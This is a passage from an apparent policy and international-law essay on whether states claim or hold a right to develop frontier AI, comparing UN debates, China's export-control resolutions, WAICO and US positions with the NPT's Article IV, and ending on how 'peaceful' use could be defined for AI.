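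This is the strongest part of China's complaint, but China has not offered proof that would answer the military reason for the restrictions. A non-nuclear-weapon state that buys a reactor admits IAEA inspectors, whereas data centres have no equivalent inspectorate.

Other countries also have some reason to worry. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued a rule that would have capped advanced chip imports for most countries, including Brazil, Indonesia and Malaysia. The Trump administration dropped it that May, before companies had to comply with most of it. According to Financial Express' *What is WAICO?*, the US government extended export controls in June 2026 to two finished models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, from the American company Anthropic. Anthropic provides its models as an online service, so export controls can now cut off a government's access even though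 no goods cross a border.

### The Western reply

Western governments answered at the UN that the supplier groups benefit everyone, because any country can adopt their published control lists and guidelines, and sellers are more willing to sell to buyers whose controls they trust. These governments also deny that export controls have measurably affected economic development. SIPRI adds that none of the three weapons treaties obliges a party to transfer technology.

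American officials have said that export controls affect less than 1 per cent of world trade and that the United States refuses less than 10 per cent of licence applications. China's ministry replies that this share of trade contains the most advanced equipment, and that most of the refused applications come from developing countries.

The first half of the reply is convincing, because a country that cannot buy the machine it needs is not helped much if the rest of its trade is unaffected. The second half is weaker. The ministry gives no count, and because China calls itself a developing country, refusals to Chinese buyers could account for much of the total.

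In the 2024 debate, some governments said more or less openly that China was using the resolution to pursue its own grievance, and that military–civil fusion was one of the main obstacles to effective controls. They may be right, but the grievance could still be justified.

So far the resolutions have had little practical effect on the supplier groups. Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 did far more damage, because Russia belongs to three of the groups, which all need consensus for major decisions. Russia has reportedly blocked new entries on the Wassenaar list, which pushes other members towards controls agreed among fewer countries. China compares such arrangements with the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, through which Western states restricted sales to the Soviet bloc during the Cold War. SIPRI worries that, in the longer term, non-aligned countries will stop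 copying the groups' lists into their own law.

### "Equal rights to develop and use AI"

President Xi Jinping announced China's main statement on AI, the *Global AI Governance Initiative*, in October 2023, one day after Washington tightened its chip rules. The timing was probably a coincidence, since such a text takes more than a day to prepare. In it, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2023) said that all countries, whatever their size, strength or social system, "should have equal rights to develop and use AI". The ministry opposed both "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries' AI development and the disruption of the AI supply chain through "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures". The text does not name the United States but clearly refers to it.

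The Initiative's claim to "equal rights" differs from a claim to an "inalienable right" because it would be compatible with a rule that stopped every country from building a certain kind of AI. In the Initiative, China also supported testing AI systems by level of risk, keeping AI under human control, and holding UN discussions on an international institution to govern the technology. China was therefore objecting to limits that some states set for others, rather than to all regulation.

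Unlike Article IV, however, the Initiative does not make the equal rights conditional on peaceful use. It calls on governments, especially those of major countries, to be "prudent and responsible" about military AI.

### What the Assembly agreed in July 2024

China then sought the UN General Assembly's backing for a resolution on AI. On 1 July 2024 the Assembly adopted resolution 78/311, *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence*, by consensus, with more than 140 countries as sponsors. Capacity-building means helping countries acquire the skills, equipment and institutions to use a technology. The agreed text is considerably weaker than China's own.

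| Subject | China's Initiative, 2023 | Resolution 78/311, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Entitlement | Countries "should have equal rights" | States "should enjoy equal opportunities", with respect for intellectual property |
| Sharing technology | Share knowledge; release AI technology on open-source terms | Transfer "on mutually agreed terms" |
| Barriers | Opposes monopolies and "unilateral coercive measures" | Calls for a "non-discriminatory business environment" |
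| Military AI | Calls for prudence | Excluded |
| Institutions | Discuss a UN-based body to govern AI | Asks for a report on developing countries' difficulties |

Equal opportunity is weaker than a right, because a state has it as long as nobody bars it from competing, even if it cannot afford the chips. The Assembly put the phrase in the preamble, not in the numbered paragraphs that ask governments to act. Apart from human rights, the only rights in the resolution are intellectual property rights, which belong mostly to the companies whose technology poorer countries want.

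The phrase "on mutually agreed terms" leaves the decision with the owner, who can refuse. The main paragraph on assistance "encourages" states to provide it, especially developed countries and "those developing countries in a position to do so". Article IV contains nearly the same qualification, but under it the parties "shall" cooperate. The Assembly did not oblige anyone to supply anything, and could not have done so through a resolution of this kind.

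The Assembly stated that the resolution "does not touch the development or use of artificial intelligence for military purposes". This exclusion helped to make agreement possible, but it leaves out the issue that matters most for chip controls. The United States says it restricts chips because of their military uses, so it can support the whole resolution and still restrict their sale.

China did keep some useful language in the resolution. The Assembly called for a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment" throughout the life of AI systems, and noted with concern that actions contrary to international law could hinder AI development. China's UN ambassador, Fu Cong, used the business-environment language the same day to criticize a proposed American rule to restrict and monitor investment in Chinese AI, chips and quantum computing. He said such measures did not foster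 an inclusive business environment, according to *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support on closing the gap*, an Associated Press report carried by ABC News.

Some of the wording looks American. The United States has long insisted that UN texts on technology transfer include the phrase "mutually agreed terms". The phrase "safe, secure and trustworthy" comes from the title of the Assembly's first resolution on AI, which the United States led and the Assembly adopted in March 2024, with China among its 123 co-sponsors. Fu thanked Washington for its "positive role" in "this whole process", which suggests that American diplomats took part in the drafting. So the differences from the 2023 Initiative probably show roughly what China gave up to reach consensus.

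The United States had little reason to object to what remained. The text did not restrict American export controls, and blocking a resolution on help for poor countries would have been embarrassing so soon after China had supported the American resolution. Both governments also wanted to be seen leading on AI at the UN. The consensus is good evidence that states agree on helping poorer countries use AI, but not that they accept a right to develop it.

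### Back to the word "right"

China and its partners soon began describing the resolution as stronger than it was. The Shanghai Cooperation Organization, a security and economic group that includes China, Russia, India, Pakistan and Iran, issued a declaration at its Tianjin summit on 1 September 2025. In the declaration, which Geopolitechs' *AI in Council of Heads of State of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization* gives in English, the members emphasised that, in line with the Assembly's resolution on capacity-building, "all countries enjoy the equal right to develop and use AI". The resolution contains no such right. The declaration in effect returned to the wording of the 2023 Initiative while citing the UN for it, and changed "should have" to "enjoy", as though the right already existed.

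Later that month, Chinese deputy foreign minister Ma Zhaoxu told a UN meeting in New York that all countries "have the right to AI development" and are entitled to share in its results on an equal footing (Ma, 2025, *Remarks by H.E. Ma Zhaoxu Deputy Minister of Foreign Affairs*). He presented this as part of sovereign equality, the principle that all states have the same legal standing. That principle supports the freedom to develop AI quite well, but it does not explain why one state would owe another a share of the results.

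The November 2025 white paper combined the two lines of argument. It repeats the government's claim to an "inalienable right" to take part in the fullest possible exchange and opposes the use of export controls for "decoupling". A separate chapter on new technologies applies the language of Article IV to AI, promising to remove "deliberately created sci-tech barriers" so that "all countries have the right to develop and use technologies for peaceful purposes".

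The promise appears in a section on military applications of AI. A few lines later the government says that China will not enter an AI arms race but is advancing its "military intelligence", meaning the use of AI in its armed forces. American officials could cite the section to support their own argument, since the government claims a right to peaceful technology there while describing its military plans.

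In a July 2026 paper for UN talks on the security of information technology, China also said that states "have the right to independently choose their paths of digital intelligent technology development", as quoted in ChinaTechNews' *China’s AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (2026). This claim is based on "digital sovereignty" and is mainly a demand for non-interference. A government could use it equally to defend building a powerful model or setting strict rules on foreign ones.

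### Training, plans and an organisation in Shanghai

The practical follow-up has mostly focused on skills and applications. Resolution 78/311 asked the Secretary-General to report to the session that began in September 2025 on the difficulties developing countries face in AI capacity-building. The request did not mention export controls. China issued a capacity-building plan in September 2024 and a Global AI Governance Action Plan in July 2025. Two more plans, one on development and one on ethics, came out at the 2026 World AI Conference in Shanghai, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC ends in Shanghai on a high note* (2026).

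Xi also promised developing countries 5,000 places in AI training courses and seminars over five years, or about eight a year for each of the 130 or so countries that call themselves developing. The offer is useful but small compared with the inequality that China describes.

China's most ambitious step was to found the World AI Cooperation Organization. Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, in *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment* (2026), describes it as an independent intergovernmental body that follows the purposes of the UN Charter and promotes cooperation and global governance so that AI develops in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from the Regional Commonwealth in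 the Field of Communications, a body of mostly post-Soviet states, lists the organization's main functions as harmonising technical standards, making systems work together and supporting open-source software.

Neither summary mentions a right to develop AI, a duty to supply chips or any power to inspect. The new organisation seems to have taken on the IAEA's promotional role but not its inspections, which suppliers could rely on when they sold reactors. Ma (2025) set out its goals at the Shanghai conference in *Remarks by H.E. Ma Zhaoxu Deputy Minister of Foreign Affairs*, describing a platform that would connect "supply with demand" and break down barriers to the international flow of what AI production needs. That aim conflicts with export controls, but the organisation can do little about them without the main chip-supplying countries.

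The founders included Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, along with ten African and twelve Asian countries, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). Indonesia, Malaysia, Pakistan and South Africa were among them. Eight more countries, including Iran, Vietnam and Tanzania, signed on 30 and 31 July (Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026)). By mid-August there were 38 signatories.

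Signatories must still ratify or accept the agreement to become members. In November a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said that China had been the first to ratify it, according to *La Cina vuole dettare le regole dell'intelligenza artificiale. L'Europa resta indietro*, a report in the Italian newspaper La Verità. Russia accepted it by a decree that took effect on 26 November, according to the Russian site Klerk.ru.

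No member of the G7 or the European Union was among Waico's founders (The Business Times' *The real purpose of Waico, China’s AI club*). China has since approached the European Commission about joining, according to the Azerbaijani site Zerkalo.az, and its ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, publicly called on the United States to join shortly before the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen (UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico organization*).

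The United States has its own group, Pax Silica, which aims to secure supply chains for minerals, chips and AI infrastructure. India and the European Union have joined it. ChinaTechNews reported in August that Washington was drafting a letter to tell 35 countries that they could not belong to both groups. Sending it would strengthen China's complaint about "exclusive groups" more than any resolution has.

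### China's motives and its own controls

Supporters largely accept China's stated purpose. Xiong (2026), in *When the South Writes Its Own AI Rules*, argues that rich countries ask how to govern the most advanced AI, while most of the new organisation's members first need the means to build and use any AI. Xiong cites Shen Yi of Fudan University, who wants cooperation to move from letting poorer countries use finished products to building capabilities with them. In his speech at the 2026 conference, Xi called on the world to avoid a "new historical injustice" in AI. Xiong overstates by placing all the founders in the Global South, since Russia, Belarus and Serbia were among them. But developing countries do need the means to build and use AI, and China's claim on their behalf predates the 2022 chip controls.

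Sceptics think China wants customers, influence over standards and relief from the chip controls. Analysts interviewed by Reuters and quoted in Financial Express divide power over AI into access to chips, the ability to train models, access to the latest finished models, and influence over standards. The United States leads in much of this. China can offer cheap models that anyone may download, and a standards body in Shanghai could help make them the default. It is much less able to offer advanced chips, which Chinese companies themselves have trouble getting. Its partners may therefore end up using Chinese systems more than building their own, which is the kind of cooperation Shen wants to move away from.

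These motives are compatible, since a government can resent a restriction on its own industry and sincerely think that the same kind of restriction hurts others. China's behavior as a supplier is a better test of the principle.

China has a full system of export controls, which the white paper describes in favourable terms. Its Export Control Law covers military, nuclear and dual-use goods, and new dual-use regulations took effect in December 2024. Since 2020 China has also required licences to export some AI technology, including certain recommendation algorithms. In August 2023, two months before Xi opposed disruption of the AI supply chain, it began requiring licences to export gallium and germanium. The chip industry uses both metals, and China is the dominant producer of both.

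On 2 December 2024, the General Assembly adopted China's third resolution against undue restrictions, and the United States tightened its chip export controls again. The next day, China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, citing national security. It suspended the ban in November 2025 after a trade truce.

China can defend this ban as lawful retaliation, and it had already said in its working paper that every state may control dual-use goods. But the ban covered civilian as well as military buyers, so American companies with only peaceful uses for the metals lost their supply. A general right to the fullest possible exchange for peaceful purposes would protect those companies too.

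## Do other states claim a right to develop frontier AI?

A government that wants to "develop AI" may mean building an app that advises farmers or a model that rivals the best American ones. China's phrase "develop and use AI" covers both, much as "nuclear energy" in Article IV can cover hospital isotopes and centrifuges. Most governments that have spoken about AI at the UN want much less than a right to build frontier models. They make four claims, often in the same speech.

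| Claim | Dated example | How common |
|---|---|---|
| A share in the benefits | Belize, September 2026 | Nearly universal among developing countries; the General Assembly backed the aim by consensus in 2024 |
| A voice in the rules | Democratic Republic of the Congo, September 2026 | About as common, and the European Union also wants the UN to have a central role |
| Freedom from supply barriers | Group of 77, September 2023 | Common but disputed; 105 states voted for China's 2024 resolution against "undue" export controls |
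| Freedom to build the most capable models | United States, February 2026 | Rare, at least as an open claim |

Nobody has counted speeches by type of claim, so the last column is an estimate from votes and joint statements.

### The September 2026 debates

Khalilur Rahman, the Bangladeshi foreign minister who chaired the General Assembly's annual debate in September 2026, said 128 delegations had raised AI, up from five four years earlier. He said many of them had asked who designs the technology, who benefits, who bears the risks and who answers for any harm, according to The Straits Times' *At UN, developing nations call for bigger say in shaping AI future* (2026), a Reuters report. Those questions are mostly about benefits and rules.

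The prime minister of Belize, John Briceño, said that AI could widen access to knowledge and improve public services if it were governed well, but could leave developing countries "dependent on technologies and rules designed elsewhere" if it were governed badly. He was asking for good governance of a technology that he expected others to build.

Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, went somewhat further at a Security Council session on AI held during the same gathering. She said developing countries could not be "mere users of technologies designed elsewhere", nor simply receive standards they had little part in shaping. Her country mines much of the world's cobalt and tantalum, which electronics makers need, but makes almost none of the finished electronics. Her objection to being a mere user implies a wish to design AI too. But she did not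 claim that anyone owed her country the means to do so, or that it should be free to train models of any capability.

Developing countries can gain a good deal from AI without training frontier models. The World Bank said in August 2026 that AI could bring them a century's worth of development in a decade if they acted quickly on electricity, internet connections and skills. The International Monetary Fund's estimate was far more modest. It found that, under the right circumstances, AI could add about 4 per cent to sub-Saharan Africa's economy over ten years.

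Wealthy governments also want a say in the rules. António Costa, who chairs meetings of the European Union's leaders, told the Assembly that the UN should play a "central role" in setting global AI standards, according to The Brussels Times' *EU calls for global AI rules and UN reform amid rising conflicts* (2026). He worried about control by a few large companies, most of them American.

### The Russian draft

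Two months later the European Union voted against a Russian draft resolution that affirmed the UN's central role in discussing AI. The Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic and financial matters, approved the draft on 24 November 2026. Russian diplomats reported the vote as 79 to 57, with 42 abstentions. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) gives 47 abstentions, but it gives the same figure for a vote on trade at that meeting, so one of the two may be a mistake.

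The draft supports two bodies that the Assembly created in 2025, a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Russia said the draft was meant to take stock of their first year. According to the Russian legal news agency RAPSI, it also stresses technology transfer, stronger technological capacity, "digital sovereignty" and narrowing the digital divide. Russian diplomats said the draft opposes the monopolisation of AI by a handful of companies and states. It excludes military uses and calls for respect for human rights throughout the life of AI systems. The provisions that Russia publicised include no right to develop AI, and none deals specifically with the most capable models.

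| Vote | States named in reports |
|---|---|
| In favour | Russia, with its co-sponsors Belarus, Burkina Faso, Nicaragua and North Korea; Brazil, China, Egypt, India, Iran, Mexico, Qatar |
| Against | United States, United Kingdom, European Union members, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan, Norway, Switzerland, Paraguay |
| Abstaining | Zambia |

Russia's deputy ambassador, Dmitry Chumakov, said the draft's supporters did not want "a handful of states and corporations" to decide how they developed digital technology, according to *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026), an article by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. He accused Western governments of using pretexts to delay important decisions and said some had opposed putting help for developing countries first.

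The opponents mostly gave other reasons. Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, said its objections were mainly procedural. Ireland, speaking for the European Union, said Russia was trying to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before governments had discussed its substance. The United States said the draft favoured particular technologies, probably meaning open-source software, since Chumakov acknowledged complaints that earlier versions paid it too much attention. He also acknowledged complaints that Russia had quoted selectively from the summary of the Global Dialogue, and said his delegation had removed the most contentious passages.

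The procedural explanation is fairly convincing for the Europeans, whose leaders had just called for a larger UN role. It is less convincing for the United States, which had voted against the scientific panel itself in February. Chumakov's claim that most delegations rejected the Western arguments goes too far, because the 57 opponents and 42 abstainers together outnumbered the 79 supporters.

Some states had reservations. Mexico voted in favour but asked governments to respect the mandates the Assembly had already given the two bodies. Zambia abstained because nobody had secured the money for poorer countries to take a proper part in the next Global Dialogue. Zambia had been one of the 28 states that proposed the Chinese-led draft on AI capacity-building in June 2024, according to the General Assembly's text of that draft. That resolution passed by consensus with more than 140 sponsors.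 Russia asked for much the same help for developing countries but won barely half as many supporters, so the vote is a poor measure of how many states want a share in AI.

The draft approved in committee becomes an Assembly resolution only if the full Assembly adopts it. The Assembly was due to consider it in December 2026. The same 193 states sit in both bodies, so the Assembly seldom rejects drafts that pass in committee. Even if adopted, the resolution will not oblige any state to share technology.

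### BRICS, the Group of 77, Africa and India

BRICS, a group of large emerging economies including Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, has come closer to claiming a right. In a statement issued in Rio de Janeiro on 6 July 2025, its leaders linked AI governance to digital sovereignty and the right to development. They affirmed that all countries were entitled to harness the benefits of AI, build up their research capacity and regulate the technology for themselves. Research capacity could include training large models, but the leaders did not say so. They also wanted the UN at the centre of global rules, which implies accepting that each state's freedom may have limits.

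The Group of 77, a bloc of more than 130 developing countries, has concentrated on barriers to technological development. At a summit in Havana in September 2023, its leaders rejected technological monopolies and other unfair practices that hold back developing countries, though they were speaking about technology in general rather than AI specifically. Their complaint resembles the Non-Aligned Movement's objection to nuclear export controls, but AI has no equivalent of Article IV, paragraph 2, that they could cite against a supplier that refuses to sell.

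African governments have mostly asked for investment. The African Union's continental AI strategy of July 2024 focuses on uses such as farming, health and education, and on the data, skills and computing facilities they need. At a summit in Kigali in April 2025, African governments backed a declaration that proposed a $60 billion fund for AI on the continent. Such a fund could buy a lot of compute, but the declaration did not describe the supply of compute as something foreign governments owed.

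India has supported several of these positions at once. It joined the 2025 Shanghai Cooperation Organization declaration that all countries "enjoy the equal right to develop and use AI", and voted for Russia's draft a year later. Yet it abstained on China's 2024 resolution against undue export controls and has joined Pax Silica, the American-led group on chip supply chains. In February 2025 Prime Minister Narendra Modi told an AI summit in Paris that governance also meant ensuring access for all, especially in poorer countries short of compute, talent, data and money.

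India's domestic policy is more ambitious than its speeches abroad. In March 2024 the government approved a programme of about 104 billion rupees (then about $1.25 billion), which includes subsidised access to advanced chips and support for Indian companies training their own models. India is using its freedom to develop AI without asking anyone to recognise that freedom. For this purpose a reliable supply of American chips is more useful than a UN text, which may explain why India joins Washington's supply group while also signing statements about equal rights.

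The Non-Aligned Movement has detailed positions on nuclear fuel but no well-known position on frontier AI. One of its clearest demands on AI is for a treaty on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action. Its members resist new limits on peaceful nuclear technology, but they want limits on these weapons, which they fear others will use against them.

### The American claim

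The United States seldom speaks of a right to develop AI, but it defends the freedom to do so more firmly than any other state. In February 2026 the UN General Assembly voted 117 to 2 to approve the 40 members of its scientific panel on AI. Only the United States and Paraguay voted against, according to Broadband Breakfast's *UN Approves Scientific Panel on Impact of AI, U.S. Votes 'No'* (2026), an Associated Press report. America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favor, as did Russia and China.

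Lauren Lovelace, a counsellor at the American mission, called the panel a serious overreach of the UN's mandate. She said that AI governance was not for the UN to dictate and that Washington would not give authority over AI to international bodies that authoritarian governments might influence, Shorouk News reported in Arabic. She added that the United States, as the world leader in AI, would do everything it could to speed up innovation and build infrastructure.

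In Hohfeld's terms, this is a claim to a liberty. The United States says it has no duty to hold back and does not intend to accept one. The law currently supports this claim, since no treaty caps the capability of civilian AI and states may generally do what no rule forbids. American officials don't need a savings clause like Article IV, which protects states that have agreed to limits, because the United States has not agreed to any.

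Lovelace's objection to the panel was less convincing. The panel's members are scientists who serve three-year terms assessing evidence, and they cannot order anyone to stop training a model. A better American argument is that an official assessment of the risks could become the basis for limits, and that a secretive government might then agree to them and cheat while an open one complied. That worry is reasonable, because inspectors could not currently detect such cheating reliably. But it is a reason to insist on verification before accepting limits, and gives little support to opposing a scientific panel.

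At the Security Council session in September 2026, an American representative again opposed global governance of AI and transferring responsibility to international organisations. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for restrictions and close cooperation on safety. He said the opposing view served some major powers' attempt to keep their technological superiority through monopoly and digital hegemony, according to the Russian technology site CNews.

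China was therefore asking for limits that the United States was refusing, even though China speaks of a right to AI development and the United States does not. China's position is consistent, since it has claimed equal rights, not unlimited ones. It also suits China's interests, because a state that is behind loses less from a common limit and may gain time to catch up.

President Trump told the Assembly the same month that the United States was far ahead of China and everyone else in AI, and meant to stay there. Freedom to build is not enough to keep a lead, since a rival with the same freedom might catch up. The United States can refuse to sell its own chips without infringing anyone's liberty, but its export rules also restrict foreign companies' sales of products that depend on American technology. A government affected by those rules can fairly say that the United States is limiting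 others' development while rejecting limits on its own.

Russia defends the same kind of freedom in military AI. On 6 November 2025 the Assembly's disarmament committee approved two resolutions calling for more international scrutiny of the risks of military AI. Russia and the United States opposed them (Klare 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*). The resolution on AI in nuclear command systems passed by 118 votes to 9, with France and Israel also voting against, according to the United Nations. A year later Russia's ambassador to the UN still said he saw no reason for additional limits on military AI, according to the Russian news site 72news. Russia wants the UN to have a central role in civilian AI, where American companies lead, but has resisted its involvement in military AI, where any limits would affect Russia's own forces.

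### Has anyone invoked Article IV?

No state appears to have invoked Article IV or a comparable right to oppose a proposed limit on frontier AI. A diplomat may have done so in a closed meeting or a little-noticed speech, but no major government or bloc publicly holds this position. Article IV covers only nuclear energy, so a state could cite it only as an analogy.

States have also had little occasion to make the argument, because governments have not begun to negotiate a binding ceiling on training compute or on what models can do. China and its partners have invoked rights against export controls and monopolies. The United States has objected to a UN panel and to global governance in general, without relying on any treaty right.

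Other states' silence about a right to develop frontier AI is weak evidence that they would accept a limit on their development of it. Hardly any of them can train a frontier model, so few have needed to decide whether they are entitled to. Most non-aligned states could not enrich uranium either, yet they defended the right to do so against President Bush's 2004 plan to deny the technology to states that did not already have it. A proposal to confine frontier AI to its present developers would probably provoke a similar response, including from governments that have so far asked only for training courses and a say in how AI is governed.

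## What would a right to develop AI rest on, and what would count as peaceful?

A government can oppose a ceiling on frontier AI without first finding a right to develop it. No treaty caps the abilities of civilian AI. Under the Lotus principle, which Joyner used in Iran's defence, states may do whatever international law does not prohibit, so anyone who wants to stop a state from training a large model has to find a rule against it. The principle comes from a case about a 1926 collision on the high seas between a French steamer, the *Lotus*, and a Turkish ship. Turkey prosecuted a French officer, France objected, and the international court sided with Turkey because France could not point to a rule against the prosecution. "Restrictions upon the independence of States cannot therefore be presumed", the judges wrote.

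### A freedom that needs no treaty

The right in Article IV began as a freedom of the same kind. Shaker records that Romania's delegate to the 1968 conference of non-nuclear-weapon states called the right "inherent" in each state's sovereign right to independent economic development. Ten years later, the UN General Assembly's special session on disarmament said that non-proliferation measures should not jeopardise the inalienable rights of "all States" to develop peaceful nuclear programmes, which included states that had never joined the NPT. If those states also had the right, the treaty cannot have been its source.

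A savings clause like Article IV would have no effect until a treaty limits AI. Goodman bases the nuclear right on sovereignty over natural resources, a basis that suits uranium better than software. Romania's argument from economic independence applies to AI with little change.

A treaty binds only the states that join it, so a state that stays out keeps its freedom to develop AI. The Security Council could still take that freedom away, since its orders prevail over treaties and ordinary freedoms. But the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, can each veto such an order, so in practice the Council could stop only other states.

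The freedom also does not include harming others. In 1949 the International Court of Justice held, in a case about mines in Albanian waters, that a state must not knowingly let its territory be used for acts contrary to the rights of other states. A government that ignored clear warnings about a dangerous model in its territory might be liable for damage the model caused abroad, though no court has ruled on such a case.

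A freedom to develop AI does not, by itself, oblige anyone to sell chips. Governments that want more than non-interference have to look for a legal basis in other parts of international law.

| Source | Who owes something | What they owe | Force against a later AI treaty or a Council order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration on the Right to Development (1986) | All UN members, but only politically | Cooperation on development | None in law |
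| Article 15 of the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights (1966) | The covenant's parties, more than 170 states, but not the United States | Respect for freedom of research; steps to spread the benefits of science | Parties would have to justify a treaty's limits; none against the Council |
| General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade | Members of the World Trade Organization | No export bans or quotas, with exceptions | A state outside the treaty could challenge a trade ban; none against the Council |
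| General Assembly resolutions on AI and peaceful uses | Nobody, in law | Nothing enforceable | None |

### The right to development

The General Assembly adopted the Declaration on the Right to Development by 146 votes to 1, with the United States against and eight states abstaining, including Britain, West Germany and Japan. Article 1 calls development "an inalienable human right", using the same adjective as Article IV of the NPT, but gives the right to "every human person and all peoples". The international lawyer Subedi, in *Declaration on the Right to Development*, writes that individuals can therefore make claims against the state. He thinks the text can also be read as giving rights to states, such as the right to make their own development policies. A national AI programme would be one such policy. But he accepts that the declaration is not legally binding and does not clearly specify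 anyone's obligations.

The right to development is binding in Africa under Article 22 of the African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights. The best-known case, from 2010, concerned the Endorois, a community that Kenya had evicted from its ancestral land to make a game reserve. The African Commission found that Kenya had violated the community's right to development. The Endorois were a people making a claim against their own government, so the case is a poor precedent for a government demanding technology from another government.

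Parts of the declaration favour limits on dangerous technology. Article 7 supports disarmament under effective international control. Article 9 (reprinted in the United Nations' *Development is a human right*) bars any reading of the declaration that is contrary to the purposes of the UN, the first of which is to maintain peace.

Supporters of a right to development want a binding treaty, and the UN Human Rights Council has sent the General Assembly a draft covenant. In November 2024 the Assembly's human rights committee backed a resolution that took note of the plan, by 129 votes to 25 with 30 abstentions, according to Third World Network. Cuba introduced the resolution for the Non-Aligned Movement. In September 2026 China's representative, Sun Lei, called for progress on a convention at a meeting marking the declaration's fortieth anniversary (Zhang, 2026, *UN calls for renewed efforts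 to realize right to development*).

Sun said that all countries have an equal right to pursue development, whereas the declaration gives that right to people. In the same speech, he described AI as a challenge for states to address jointly. He did not claim that the right to development covers building AI models. Even if a covenant comes into force, it will bind only its parties, and the United States, the one state that voted against the declaration, is unlikely to join.

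### The right to share in science

Article 15 of the covenant on economic and social rights already binds its parties to recognise everyone's right to enjoy the benefits of scientific progress and to respect "the freedom indispensable for scientific research". The UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, which monitors the covenant, interpreted the article in *General comment No. 25* (2020). Such comments carry weight but do not bind the parties. In the committee's view, the right covers taking part in science as well as receiving its products, so access to models built elsewhere is not enough to satisfy it. This interpretation helps a country like the Democratic Republic of the Congo, whose foreign minister objected to being a mere user.

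The right belongs to individuals, and the duty falls first on their own government. Parties may limit the right by law for the general welfare, but they must use the least restrictive means that would work. The committee places a "strict burden of justification" on parties that limit the content of research, and a ban on training certain models would probably count as such a limit.

The committee has already considered a conflict between this right and the international drug conventions, which restrict research on substances such as cannabis, sometimes on weak evidence. It asked states to reconcile the two sets of obligations by regularly revising their policies, but did not tell them to leave the conventions. By the same reasoning, parties to an AI treaty could keep its limits but would have to review them as the evidence changed.

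China might find more help in the committee's presumption against measures that set the right back, among which it includes legal changes that "reduce the extent of international collaboration on science". The United States signed the covenant in 1977 but never ratified it, so China cannot use the presumption against American controls. Japan and the Netherlands are parties, and both have restricted sales of chipmaking machines to China. They could answer that the controls are proportionate to a security risk, and that the covenant protects researchers, not national industries.

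The committee also wrote that new technologies, including AI, "need global regulations", and urged states to promote agreements against dangerous ones. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) goes further, arguing from the model of climate litigation that human rights law obliges states to cooperate against the threat from AI and gives them a legal defence if someone challenges their restrictions. The defence is easier to accept than the duty, because governments routinely restrict research to protect lives, whereas a court that ordered them to restrict AI would have to rely on a risk whose size experts dispute.

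### Trade law and UN resolutions

Trade law comes closest to restricting chip controls. Members of the World Trade Organization promise not to ban or ration exports and not to discriminate between one another. The American licence rules for China seem to break both promises. But Article XXI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade lets a member take any action "which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests" in certain fields, including fissionable materials, goods that supply a military establishment "directly or indirectly", and emergencies in international relations. The United States would presumably argue that China's military–civil fusion makes any advanced chip an indirect military supply.

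In 2019 a panel in a dispute between Ukraine and Russia decided that judges may check whether an emergency exists, but must largely let the state decide what it needs to do in response. In December 2022 other panels rejected the United States' claim that national security justified its steel and aluminium tariffs. Three days later China opened a case against the chip controls. The United States appealed the steel and aluminium rulings to a body that had been unable to hear cases since 2019, because Washington had blocked the appointment of judges. It could also appeal to that body if China won the chip case.

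Even if China won, it would gain only a right to buy goods on the same terms as other customers. Online access to a foreign model is a service, covered by a separate agreement with its own security exception. Article XXI also lets members carry out their UN Charter obligations to keep the peace, so a state could not use trade law to resist a Security Council order.

General Assembly resolutions are recommendations, but they can help show that a rule of customary law exists. Such a rule requires consistent practice by states that believe the law demands it. In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice found that a series of Assembly resolutions against the weapons had not established a customary ban, partly because many states had voted against the resolutions or abstained. Many states also voted against China's resolutions on peaceful uses or abstained. The 2024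 resolution on AI capacity-building passed by consensus, but states agreed only that they "should enjoy equal opportunities".

### What "peaceful" means for uranium

The NPT does not define "peaceful", and other treaties use the word differently. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 reserves the continent for peaceful purposes and bans military measures. In space, the United States has long taken "peaceful" to mean "non-aggressive", which allows military satellites. China's 2025 white paper claims a right to peaceful technology alongside its plans for military AI, a combination that is inconsistent under the Antarctic meaning of the word but not under the American one.

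Nuclear inspectors can usually do without a definition of "peaceful". Under the standard safeguards agreement, they try to detect in good time the diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material to weapons "or for purposes unknown". Missing material is enough to raise the alarm, even without proof that a state is building a bomb. This method works because a kilogram of uranium in a weapon is no longer in the reactor store, and because every uranium bomb needs a roughly known amount.

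### Why purpose is a poor test for AI

Copying an AI model for a military project leaves the original in place, so no inventory would show a loss. Inspectors could count chips, but the same chips can train a medical model one week and a tool for attacking power grids the next without being moved. A model that finds software flaws for people who repair them can also find them for attackers.

Some of the harms feared from AI could occur without any diversion from peaceful use. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) lists four: loss of human control over AI systems, misuse, war between great powers, and a lasting authoritarian order. Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a California nonprofit that expects advanced AI to end in catastrophe unless governments halt its development.

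| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies develop AI with little regulation | High | High | Middling |
| The US government runs a national project to dominate AI | High | Low | High |

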